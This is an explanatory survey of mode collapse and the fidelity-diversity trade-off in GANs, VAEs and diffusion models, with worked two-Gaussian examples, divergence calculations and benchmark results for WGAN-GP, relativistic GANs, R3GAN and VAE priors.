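# Mode collapse and the trade-off between diversity and fidelity in GANs, VAEs and diffusion models

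## The three kinds of model, and what diversity and fidelity mean

A generative model is a program that learns from examples, such as photographs, and produces new ones of the same kind. Its output can fail in two ways. Individual samples may be poor, with smeared faces or five-legged dogs. Or each sample may be fine but the whole set too narrow, as when a model trained on pictures of every breed of dog produces only terriers. This narrowness is usually called mode collapse. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), variational autoencoders (VAEs) and diffusion models are prone to the two failures in different degrees, and much of what engineers do to reduce one makes the other worse.

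Formally, the task treats the training examples as random draws from a probability distribution over all possible images. Nobody knows this distribution, but it gives some probability to anything that could pass for a photograph and next to none to television static. The model defines its own distribution, and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring that distribution close to the data's. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that closeness has to be defined by a measure of discrepancy that can be estimated from a finite set of examples. There are many such measures, and they differ in which mistakes they penalize most.

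### How each family makes a sample

All three kinds of model start from random numbers. A network that always received the same input would always return the same picture, so the variety has to come from random input. In GANs and VAEs this input is a vector called the latent code, which is drawn from a fixed distribution called the prior, usually a standard Gaussian.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the GAN in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A network called the generator turns a latent code into an image in one pass. During training, a second network, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The generator's parameters are then adjusted to make the discriminator wrong more often. The generator never receives the training images directly and learns about them only through the discriminator,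 as Goodfellow (2016) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*. Once training ends, only the generator is needed to produce images. A GAN has no formula for the probability of a given image, so it cannot be used to calculate how likely it was to produce a particular real photograph.

A VAE, introduced in 2013, also has two networks, but these work together. The encoder compresses an image into a narrow Gaussian distribution over short codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that distribution. Older autoencoders compressed each image into a single code and were no use for generation, because a code picked at random usually decoded to nonsense, as Shirvani (2026) recounts in the survey *Image Generation Models*. The VAE's training objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), includes a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to a Gaussian prior, so a code drawn from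 the prior falls in a region the decoder was trained on. To make a new image, the user draws a code from the prior and decodes it once, without using the encoder.

Diffusion models generate images in many small steps. During training, a fixed procedure gradually adds noise to an image until only noise is left, and a network learns to reverse the process. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time. Coarse structure appears before fine detail. Lai and colleagues point out that this makes sampling slower than a single pass but easy to steer, since each step is a chance to push the unfinished image towards a label or text prompt, a technique called guidance. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, describes diffusion models as the driving force behind today's leading systems.

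### Fidelity, diversity and modes

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, define fidelity as how closely generated samples resemble real ones, and diversity as how fully they cover the variability of the real ones. Someone could therefore judge fidelity one picture at a time, but diversity, or coverage, is a property of the whole output. It includes getting the proportions right. If a tenth of the dogs in the real pictures are spaniels, about a tenth of the generated dogs should be too.

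A mode is a region where the data distribution concentrates probability, such as one breed of dog in one pose. Photographs of sitting spaniels vary, but they are much closer to one another than to photographs of running greyhounds, and few photographs fall in between. A model drops a mode when it generates that kind of data too seldom or never. Naeem and colleagues simulate two ways in which a perfect copy of a distribution with several modes could shrink to one mode. In the first, the modes vanish one at a time. In the second, the copy gradually produces fewer samples from every mode but one, so for most of the process all the modes are still present and counting them would not reveal the loss.

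In mode collapse, a model's output concentrates on too few kinds of sample. A model that has lost one rare dog breed has dropped a mode but hasn't collapsed in any serious sense. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of a "Helvetica scenario" in which the generator maps too many different latent codes to the same image, and Goodfellow later defined mode collapse in much the same way. He wrote that complete collapse is rare in practice, but partial collapse is common, with many images sharing the same colours or textures, or showing different views of the same dog. Mode collapse is distinct from posterior collapse, a VAE failure in which the decoder ignores the latent code, and from model collapse, the decline that occurs when models train on the output of earlier models.

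Fidelity and diversity are each easy to achieve alone. A program that returns the same excellent photograph of a spaniel every time has perfect fidelity and no diversity. A program that picks a real photograph of a dog at random and blurs it beyond recognition includes every breed in the right proportion, but none of its pictures look real. Replaying the training photographs at random easily achieves both, but it is useless because the goal is to produce new examples. Good fidelity and diversity are therefore not enough to judge a model.

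Often a single parameter can move a model between the extremes. *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), a paper on measuring fidelity and diversity, gives a very simple example. The real data follow a standard Gaussian, and the model is another Gaussian with the same centre, whose variance ranges from 0.2 to 1.5. A narrow model produces only typical points near the centre. As it widens, its samples cover more of the data's range and then extend beyond it, so fidelity should fall as diversity rises. At a variance of exactly 1, however, the model is the same as the data distribution, and there is no trade-off. Fidelity and diversity conflict because real models never match their data exactly, and choosing between them means choosing which errors to make.

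### One Gaussian fitted to two

The most common way to put a number on such errors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the data distribution and q for the model's, the definition is:

KL(p‖q) = the average, over x drawn from p, of log p(x) − log q(x)

The KL divergence between the data distribution p and the model's distribution q is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Swapping p and q changes the result. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), is an average over real data. It grows large when the model gives very little probability to something that does occur, so it mostly penalizes missing diversity. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is an average over the model's own samples. It grows large when the model produces things that hardly ever occur in the data, so it mostly penalizes missing fidelity.

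Suppose, for example, that the data are single numbers instead of images, half of them from N(−3, 1) and half from N(3, 1), where N(m, v) is the Gaussian with mean m and variance v. The data have two modes with almost nothing between them. If the model can only be a single Gaussian, it cannot match the data. Two obvious candidates are a wide Gaussian that covers both modes and a narrow one that fits the right-hand mode and misses the left.

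| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| N(0, 10), stretched over both modes | 0.46 nats | 0.94 nats |
| N(3, 1), fitted to one mode | 8.3 nats | 0.69 nats |

Forward KL is far lower for the wide Gaussian. N(0, 10) is the best single Gaussian by this measure, because the optimum has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0, and the variance is 1 for the width of each mode plus 9 for its squared distance from the centre. But N(0, 10) produces poor samples. About a quarter of them fall between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the data lie.

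An image between two modes tends to look like a blend of them. Goodfellow reproduces an example in which a model had to predict the next frame of a video of a turning head, where several slightly different positions were possible. A version trained to minimise squared error returned something like the average of those positions, with the ears practically gone and the eyes blurred.

Under reverse KL, N(3, 1) scores better than N(0, 10) instead, because it produces almost nothing implausible and isn't directly penalised for the half of the data it leaves out. The table is slightly unfair to the wide model, since N(0, 10) is the best choice for forward KL but not for reverse. Narrowing its variance to about 7.5 lowers its reverse KL to 0.84 nats, which is the best a Gaussian centred on zero can do but still worse than the 0.69 for N(3, 1). N(−3, 1) would score the same as N(3, 1). Goodfellow,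 who uses a similar figure, observes that each mode is a local minimum of the reverse KL, so which half of the data is lost can depend on where training started.

The figure of 0.69 is close to the logarithm of 2, which follows from an exact result in *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on speeding up video generation. If the modes do not overlap and a model copies one of them perfectly, its reverse KL is −log w, where w is the share of the data in that mode. Here w is one half. If the copied mode held 99% of the data, the reverse KL would be about 0.01 nats, so dropping a rare kind of data barely raises it. For a given w, the number of missing modes and their distance do not affect the reverse KL. Moving the two Gaussians out to −6 and 6 would leave the reverse KL of the one-mode model at 0.69 but raise its forward KL from 8.3 to about 35. If a model gives zero probability to a region that contains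 real data, its forward KL is infinite.

### How far the example carries over

The example gives a reasonable first guess about the three families. Minimising forward KL amounts to maximum likelihood, or choosing the parameters that make the training examples most probable. Lai and colleagues show that VAEs and diffusion models both maximise a lower bound on that likelihood, so we would expect them to favour coverage. Under ideal conditions, the original GAN game minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric divergence related to KL that Goodfellow describes as somewhat more like reverse KL. We would therefore expect GANs to make clean samples but lose modes. Blurry VAE samples and mode collapse in GANs fit this account, and for some years many researchers, including Goodfellow, thought the choice of divergence explained why GANs produced sharp samples and VAEs did not.

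This explanation is incomplete. The two directions of KL disagreed above only because a single Gaussian could not fit the data. A mixture of two Gaussians could have matched the data exactly and brought both divergences to zero. Matsumoto, Prada and colleagues (2026), who use a similar pair of unit-variance Gaussians in *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy*, stress that the two objectives share one optimum whenever the model family contains the true distribution. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) likewise ties the contrast to model families that are not expressive enough, and says only that forward KL "typically" covers modes and reverse KL "often" seeks them. A deep network is far more flexible than one Gaussian, so how much of the contrast remains is an empirical question.

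There is direct evidence that the choice of divergence does not explain why GANs make sharp images and drop modes. Goodfellow reports that GANs trained to minimise an approximation of forward KL still make sharp images and settle on a few modes. He also points out that reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent, while GANs often produce fewer. He concludes that a defect in the training procedure causes the collapse.

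A more recent result concerns reinforcement learning, which tunes an already trained model to earn a reward while a KL penalty keeps it near a reference model. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, this penalty also helps determine the distribution that training aims for. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty and several correct answers with equal rewards, that target is already concentrated for either direction of KL, so switching from reverse to forward would not by itself restore diversity. The two-Gaussian example is therefore a guide to what each objective tolerates, but a trained model's behaviour also depends on its architecture, how the optimisation went and how people sample from it.

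Researchers have studied those other factors using several kinds of evidence. Theoretical work derives what each training objective rewards, usually under ideal conditions such as unlimited data. Tests on artificial data with known modes let researchers count exactly how many a model has missed, though these problems are much simpler than photographs. For natural images the true distribution is unknown, so benchmark comparisons rely on estimated scores. *Position* (2025) ran the existing fidelity and diversity scores through a set of simple sanity checks and found that all of them failed many of the checks. Other experiments vary only how a diffusion model draws its samples, or test models on data unlike their training data. In the most practical experiments, researchers train a classifier or the next generative model on the generated images and check what it fails to learn.

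## Theory of GANs: why the adversarial game permits missing modes

When Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs, they proved that if both networks play the adversarial game optimally, the generator reproduces the data distribution, with every mode in its correct proportion. The proof relies on assumptions that don't hold in real training, and most explanations of mode collapse start from one of them.

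### The game and its ideal solution

Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real, and G(z) the image that the generator makes from latent code z. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent codes z

Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. The intended solution, called the minimax solution, is the generator with the lowest V when each generator is paired with the discriminator that maximizes V for it.

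To find that solution, fix the generator and let D be any function at all. With p for the data distribution and q for the model's, as before, each x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. Calculus gives the value of D(x) that makes this largest:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Substituting D* into V gives −log 4 + 2·JSD(p, q). JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m), where m is the equal mixture of p and q. It is zero only when p and q are equal, so the best generator copies the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that V is convex in q, so small improvements to q would lead to the solution if the discriminator reached its optimum at every step.

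The convexity argument assumes that q can be changed directly, by adding probability in one place and removing it in another. Real training changes the generator's parameters, which moves samples around. The discriminator is also a finite network, and it never reaches its optimum between generator updates. Goodfellow and colleagues updated it only once per generator update.

### How modes go missing

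In the two-Gaussian example from the previous section, with modes at −3 and 3, suppose the generator currently produces only the right-hand mode. Around 3 the model's density is twice the data's, so the optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 there. Around −3 it outputs nearly 1. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator would maximize its score by mapping every latent code to a single point on the left, where the discriminator's output is highest.

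Against any fixed discriminator, the generator does best by placing all its samples at the point where D is highest. Several researchers had asserted this before Barnett (2018) proved it in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*. Only the second term of V involves the generator, and that term is an average of separate scores, one per sample. Each score is best at that point, so the average is best when all the samples are there. Nothing in V compares generated samples with one another. Variety helps the generator only because the discriminator will later change, and a generator update does not account for that change. Minibatch features and packing, two remedies tested in later sections, give the discriminator several samples at once.

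Goodfellow makes the same point using the order of play. In the minimax problem, the generator commits first and the discriminator responds, so a collapsed generator does badly. In the maximin problem, the discriminator commits first, and the generator can respond by putting all its samples at one point. Ordinary training updates both networks at once by gradient descent, which favours neither order, but according to Goodfellow it often behaves like the maximin version.

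The usual symptom is cycling. In a run by Metz and colleagues on a mixture of two-dimensional Gaussians, which Goodfellow reproduces, the generator produced one mode at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. Cycling also occurs in a simpler game, where one player controls x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. Under gradient descent with tiny steps, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so the pair circles the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer to it.

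Researchers often describe the cycling as forgetting, because the discriminator stops rejecting a mode soon after the generator stops producing it. The formula for D* suggests that this is more than a weakness of the network's memory, since even a perfectly trained discriminator would do the same. D* depends on the generator's current output, not its past output. Once the generator stops producing a real mode, the correct score there returns to nearly 1, which gives the generator a reason to produce that mode again.

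Goodfellow reports that making more discriminator updates per generator update usually brings no clear improvement in practice, which suggests that a lagging discriminator is not the only cause of missing modes. Extra updates can also do harm, because when the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, log(1 − D) is almost flat and the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead. This gives stronger gradients early in training, but the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is still a single point.

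A GAN can also miss modes because its discriminator is too small to detect the loss, however long it trains. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) considers a generator that only replays m memorised random examples. A discriminator with unlimited capacity would detect the replay. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, for example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true distribution and any finite set of samples is log 2, the maximum. But a discriminator network with p parameters cannot distinguish the replay from the real distribution by more than a small margin ε once m reaches roughly p/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. Such a network has a limited number of effectively different settings, each of which checks one average, and a large enough random sample nearly matches all those averages at once. Extra training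 data do not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size.

StyleGAN2, a well-known face generator from 2020, has a discriminator with about 24 million parameters. For a discriminator of that size and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than two billion images, far more than the 60,000 in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A generator with two billion distinct outputs would not look collapsed. Smaller sets might also be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum. The theorem therefore shows that a generator can succeed in the adversarial game without learning the distribution, but it doesn't explain well why a generator would produce only a handful of faces. Arora and Zhang followed it up with the birthday test, an experiment on trained GANs.

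The generator's continuity is another obstacle. A Gaussian latent space is connected, and a continuous function cannot split it into separate pieces, so a generator that covers separate modes must map some latent codes into the gap between them. In the two-Gaussian example, the simplest generator that matches the data exactly has a slope of about 90 as it crosses the gap, compared with about 1.6 at the centre of each mode. With the modes at −6 and 6, the slope in the gap would have to be about 66 million.

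Suppose the generator's slope cannot exceed 10. If the crossing sits in the middle of the latent distribution, both modes get equal shares, but at least 8% of samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie. If the crossing moves out to z = 2, only about 1% of samples fall in the gap, but the mode beyond it gets about 2% of samples instead of half. This trade-off between producing blends and neglecting a mode applies equally to the decoder of a VAE, so it cannot explain why GANs in particular lose modes.

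### Is the divergence to blame?

The popular explanation from the previous section, that GANs drop modes because the Jensen–Shannon divergence resembles reverse KL, leaves all this out. The example with two Gaussians supports it only partly. When the modes are at −3 and 3, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.13 nats for the wide model N(0, 10) and 0.22 for N(3, 1), so the model that covers both modes has the lower divergence. With the modes at −6 and 6, and the wide model stretched to match, the figures are 0.30 and 0.22, so the model that covers only one mode has the lower divergence. Jensen–Shannon is between the two directions of KL, and which one it resembles depends on the data.

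In 2016, Goodfellow found that GANs still lose modes when trained on forward KL, which also counts against the explanation. This training only approximates forward KL, because a GAN's loss corresponds exactly to a divergence only when the discriminator is optimal. That caveat strengthens the case, because if the discriminator is far from optimal during training, the generator is not minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence either, and the properties of that divergence cannot cause the collapse.

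It remains possible that a different loss would make the game easier to play well, and the main theoretical remedies take this route.

### Wasserstein distance

In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) objected to the Jensen–Shannon divergence because of its gradients. In their example, the real data is spread evenly along a vertical line in the plane, and the model produces a parallel line at horizontal distance θ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, where it is 0. Its gradient is therefore zero whenever the lines are apart, so gradient descent can't use it to bring them closer together. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that images present a similar problem, because realistic ones occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and the region covered by the model will hardly overlap with it at first.

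The Wasserstein distance, or earth-mover distance, is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. For the parallel lines it is |θ|, which falls smoothly as they approach each other. For the one-mode model of the two Gaussians it is 3, because half the probability has to travel 6 units. Each generated sample that moves to the missing mode lowers the distance. Dropping a rare mode still adds little to it. If the missing mode held only 1% of the data, the distance would be 0.06.

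Nobody can compute this minimum directly for images. Arjovsky and colleagues use an equivalent form, in which a network called the critic replaces the discriminator:

W(p, q) = the largest possible value of (average of f(x) over real x − average of f(x) over generated x)

The function f can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1. The critic approximates f, and because its gradient does not vanish as it improves, engineers can train it close to its optimum before each generator update. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that this makes mode collapse "impossible", since collapse is the generator's best response to a fixed critic. Their conclusion requires an optimal critic, but the critic in their experiments was a finite network updated five times per generator update. Arora and colleagues point out that such a network measures a weaker distance than Wasserstein, one that can be close to zero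 even for very different distributions.

Keeping the slope within bounds was another difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight of the critic to a small range, such as −0.01 to 0.01, and called this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed why. Clipping pushed the weights to the two ends of the range, and the critics learned overly simple functions. In a 12-layer critic the gradients either exploded or died away. Their version, WGAN-GP, adds a penalty to the critic's loss instead:

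10 × average of (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²

Each x̂ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. The target slope is exactly 1 because a perfect critic has that slope along the line from each generated point to the real point it should move to.

Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small ImageNet images, using both the standard loss and WGAN-GP. They counted a run as successful if its Inception Score, an automatic rating based on an image classifier, passed a threshold. At a middling threshold of 5.0, 147 architectures succeeded only with WGAN-GP, 42 with both losses, 11 with neither, and none with the standard loss alone. This is good evidence that WGAN-GP makes training more reliable. It is weaker evidence about modes, because the experiment did not count them. Gulrajani and colleagues also say that they designed their set of architectures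 to show the method at its best. When equivalent architectures trained properly under both losses, sample quality was about the same.

### Comparing samples in pairs

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed a smaller change in *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). A standard discriminator scores each image alone. In the version now called relativistic pairing, the loss depends on the difference between a real image's score and a generated image's score. The original experiments used a single random seed, and the paper left the mathematical analysis for later work.

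Much of that mathematics came from Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*. They dropped the convenient assumption that one can edit probabilities directly. Instead they took n real points and n generated points, let the generated points move freely, and asked which arrangements are local minima of the generator's loss against an optimal discriminator. With two of each, the loss can take only a few values:

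| Where the two generated points are | Standard loss | Relativistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| On neither real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, one elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

A lower loss is better for the generator. Under the standard loss, a generator that puts both points in the same place scores −0.48. To reach the solution, it has to move one point away, but the loss rises to −0.35 while that point is moving, so the generator can get stuck in the collapsed arrangement. Under the relativistic loss, the same move starts at −0.35, stays there while the point is moving and ends at −0.69, so the loss never rises.

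Sun and colleagues prove that, for n points, the standard loss has nⁿ − n! such traps, one for every way of placing the generated points on real points so that at least two coincide. For ten points, that is almost ten billion traps. The relativistic loss has none, in the sense that from any arrangement there is a path to the solution along which the loss never rises. But the path can be flat, as it is in the table, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm may not find the path.

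They also looked for the traps in real training. With two clusters of data, at 0 and 4, a standard GAN got stuck at 0. At iteration 2,800, its discriminator gave about 1/3 at 0 and about 1 at 4, the values that D* takes for a collapsed generator. The standard GAN eventually escaped. The relativistic GAN also collapsed but escaped after 800 iterations, about three times faster.

Results on photographs were less consistent. Sun and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of real and generated images and is lower for better models. On CIFAR-10 with a plain network, pairing improved FID from 49.1 to 33.8. When both models used spectral normalisation, a common technique that limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change, the gain shrank to less than one point. On another image set, STL-10, the plain network did slightly worse with pairing.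 Pairing again produced large gains in some very narrow networks, and improved the FID of one quarter-width network from 45.2 to 31.3. Sun and colleagues suggest that wide networks, long training, good starting points and careful tuning all help standard GANs avoid the traps or escape them, which would explain why engineers do not always run into them.

### R3GAN

Training on a loss without traps can still fail to converge. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) prove that gradient descent does not always converge with relativistic pairing alone. They add two penalties on the squared slope of the discriminator, one averaged over real images (R1) and the other over generated images (R2), because the discriminator should be flat once the generator matches the data, so that nothing pushes the generator away. The WGAN-GP penalty pushes the slope towards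 1 even then. They prove that with either R1 or R2, training converges if it starts close enough to the solution.

Huang and colleagues tested the combinations on Stacked MNIST, a set of images made from three handwritten digits, which has exactly 1,000 equally common modes. With both penalties, the generator covered 693 modes using the standard loss and all 1,000 using the relativistic loss. The reverse KL between the generated and true proportions fell from 0.93 to 0.08. This is the cleanest GAN comparison discussed here, because only the pairing changed. With R1 alone, training diverged early under both losses, although the convergence theorem covers the relativistic one. They attribute this to the theorem's starting condition, which a new network is very unlikely to meet.

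The full model, R3GAN, combines this loss with a modernised network. It found all 1,000 modes as well, with a reverse KL of 0.029, while StyleGAN2 found 940 and WGAN-GP 959. Its FID on photographs was better than that of every diffusion model in the paper's comparison, most of which date from 2023 or earlier:

| Data set | R3GAN, one network run per image | Best diffusion model compared | Network runs per image |
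|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 35 |
| Faces, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.95 | 2.39 | 79 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 2.75 | 4.98 | 200 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 1.27 | 2.87 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 2.09 | 2.23 | 79 |

The new loss accounts for only part of these scores. Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 on faces in their shorter development runs. Removing its many special tricks raised the FID to 12.46, the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and modern network design lowered it to 7.05. They argue, plausibly, that the stable loss made the redesign possible, but the loss directly lowered FID by less than one point.

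FID mixes fidelity and diversity, so recall, the share of real images that fall within the estimated range of the generated ones, is a better measure of diversity. R3GAN reached a recall of 0.59 on 64-pixel ImageNet, well above the 0.48 of BigGAN-deep, an earlier GAN, but slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. On CIFAR-10 its recall was 0.57, against 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, a GAN with a slightly better FID. Pairing seems to have closed most of the gap in diversity on small images. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on high-resolution ImageNet or large text-to-image tasks.

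Some later papers overstate the theory. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which applies the model to embryo images, states that the paired loss "prevents mode collapse". Sun and colleagues proved only that the loss has no traps when the discriminator is optimal and the networks are flexible enough, and the convergence proof for R3GAN applies only near the solution. The count of nⁿ − n! traps in the standard loss also does not give the probability of ending up in one. That probability depends on how wide the traps are and where training starts, and nobody has derived it for networks of realistic size. The only way to find out how often a GAN loses modes is to train it many times on data with known modes and count the ones it misses.

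## Theory of VAEs: where the blur comes from

A VAE has no discriminator, and its encoder and decoder are trained on the same objective. That objective favours coverage, so VAEs tend to fail in the opposite way from GANs, producing output that covers the data broadly but looks blurred. Researchers have attributed the blur to the decoder, the encoder, the prior and the objective itself, and a simple example can separate these causes.

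### The evidence lower bound

Let r(z) be the prior, e(z|x) the Gaussian distribution of codes that the encoder assigns to image x, and d(x|z) the distribution of images that the decoder assigns to code z. The model's probability for an image, q(x), is the average of d(x|z) over codes drawn from the prior. Estimating this average by random draws is hopeless for photographs, because almost every code gives a particular photograph practically no probability. Drawing codes from the encoder instead concentrates on the few that matter, and a ratio corrects for the change:

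q(x) = average of d(x|z) · r(z) / e(z|x), over codes z drawn from e(z|x)

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, a fact called Jensen's inequality. Applying it here gives the ELBO:

log q(x) ≥ average of log d(x|z) − KL(e(z|x)‖r), with z again drawn from e(z|x)

The first term on the right rewards the decoder for rebuilding x from its code. The KL term is the penalty that keeps the encoder's codes close to the prior.

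The gap between the two sides is also a KL divergence, between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior, which is the distribution of codes given x under the current decoder. Lai and colleagues show that maximising the ELBO over the whole data set minimises the forward KL plus the average of this gap. A VAE therefore minimises the coverage-favouring objective described earlier plus a penalty for poor encoding.

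### Why the decoder averages

The standard decoder outputs an image μ(z) and treats the real image as μ(z) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every pixel. Its log-probability is then a squared error:

log d(x|z) = −‖x − μ(z)‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean. For each code z, the best decoder therefore returns the average of all the training images that could have produced z, weighted by how likely the encoder was to give each of them that code:

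μ*(z) = (average of e(z|x) · x over the data) / (average of e(z|x) over the data)

To simplify the algebra in the earlier two-Gaussian example, suppose each mode is a single point, so that half the data are exactly −3 and half exactly 3. If the encoder gives −3 the codes N(−1, 1) and gives 3 the codes N(1, 1), the formula yields μ*(z) = 3·tanh(z), a smooth S-shaped curve from −3 to 3. At z = 0, both data points are equally likely to have produced the code, so the decoder returns their average, 0. At z = 0.5 it returns about 1.39, which, like 0, does not occur in the data.

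The same arithmetic shows why a VAE blends modes where a GAN might drop one. If the decoder ignored the code and always returned 3, it would be exactly right half the time and wrong by 6 otherwise, so its average squared error would be 18. If it always returned 0, it would never be right, but its average squared error would be only 9, so minimising squared error favours 0 over 3.

Codes that overlap less produce fewer blends but have a higher KL divergence from the prior. For a one-dimensional encoder N(m, s²) and a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence is ½(m² + s² − log s² − 1), which is 0.5 nats for each data point here. *The Diffusion Encoder* (Premkumar and Lucioni, 2026) splits the average divergence into the information that a code carries about its image and the mismatch between the prior and the aggregate of all the codes that the encoder produces.

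| Encoders | KL cost (nats) | Information | Mismatch | Best decoder | Samples between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(±1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 3·tanh(z) | 27% |
| N(±2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.63 | 1.37 | 3·tanh(2z) | 14% |
| N(±1, 0.25) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 3·tanh(4z) | 7% |
| N(±1, 0.01) | 2.31 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 3·tanh(100z) | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that the user draws codes from the prior and that the decoder follows the formula exactly. Telling two equally common data points apart takes log 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. The original encoders carry half of that. Either moving their centres apart or narrowing them can supply the same amount of information, but narrowing incurs a much smaller penalty because the codes stay closer to the prior.

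### Separating the causes

Overlapping codes and the Gaussian likelihood, two common explanations for blur, cause it together. Blur requires both that several images share a code and that the loss favor their average. The KL term encourages the overlap, although a code of limited size would cause some of it anyway. A short code cannot record every hair on a dog, so a decoder trained on squared error returns the average of all the coats that fit the code, which is smooth.

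Xu, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Likelihood-Free Variational Autoencoders*, put most of the blame on the likelihood. A pixel-wise Gaussian assumes that pixels vary independently around a single mean, whereas the pixels of real fur vary together. They argue that richer priors and new architectures mostly treat the symptoms. Their own method replaces the likelihood with the energy score:

average distance from decoded images to x − ½ · average distance between pairs of decoded images

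The decoded images come from different codes for the same x, and the distances are normally not squared, which matters a great deal. With the encoders N(±1, 1), the energy score is lower for a decoder that jumps from −3 to 3 at z = 0 than for the smooth 3·tanh(z). The jumping decoder produces no blends, although the codes overlap as much as before. Xu, Wang and Sun kept the Gaussian prior and the KL penalty, and report better reconstructions and samples than those of VAEs with ordinary likelihoods. This suggests that the likelihood causes some of the blur independently of the prior.

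The Gaussian encoder is a separate problem. Premkumar and Lucioni illustrate it with data x made by squaring a standard Gaussian variable z and adding a little noise. A large value of x could have come from a code near √x or one near −√x, so the true posterior has two peaks. A Gaussian encoder must either cover one peak or stretch over both. They then trained a VAE with a cubic polynomial decoder, which could have represented the square exactly. It learned a mostly linear function instead, because a linear decoder makes the true posterior Gaussian and so easier for the encoder to match. A limited encoder can therefore make the decoder worse, even when the decoder has enough capacity. Lai and colleagues point out that deeper networks do not remove this limit, since the encoder still outputs one Gaussian per image.

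The encoder also has an amortisation gap. One network serves every image, so it may not find even the best Gaussian for each. Premkumar and Lucioni cite evidence that this gap is often the larger part of the encoder's error. They built an encoder from a diffusion model to escape the Gaussian restriction, but they present it as a proof of concept and describe the ordinary Gaussian encoder as a highly competitive baseline.

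Prior holes are regions that are likely under the prior but that the encoder hardly ever uses. They are large in the last row of the table, where the encoders are N(±1, 0.01) and about 71% of draws from the prior fall more than three standard deviations from both centres. The decoder was trained on almost no codes from these regions, so its output there need not match the ideal formula, and a smooth network would probably produce gradually changing blends between −1 and 1. The figure of 0.3% is therefore very optimistic.

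### How far is the Gaussian prior to blame?

A Gaussian prior can do harm when it doesn't match the codes that a real encoder produces, but its shape is not a problem in itself. GANs commonly use the same prior and make sharp images. In the two-point example, a more flexible encoder could avoid blur by assigning 3 to the positive half of the Gaussian and −3 to the negative half. Together the codes would match the prior exactly without overlapping, so the best decoder would return −3 or 3 for every code. The KL term would be 0.69 nats, the minimum for telling the two points apart.

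Dutta, Amballa and colleagues tested how much of the damage comes from this mismatch in *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025). They trained an ordinary VAE, froze it, then trained a second network to produce codes like the encoder's. Training the new prior is equivalent to training a Wasserstein GAN on codes instead of images. At generation time, their best version drew 500 candidate codes and chose one according to their estimated probabilities.

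| Data set | FID with the Gaussian prior | FID with the learned prior |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.34 | 8.10 |
| CelebA, 64 × 64 pixels (faces) | 48.73 | 35.90 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 108.6 | 76.43 |

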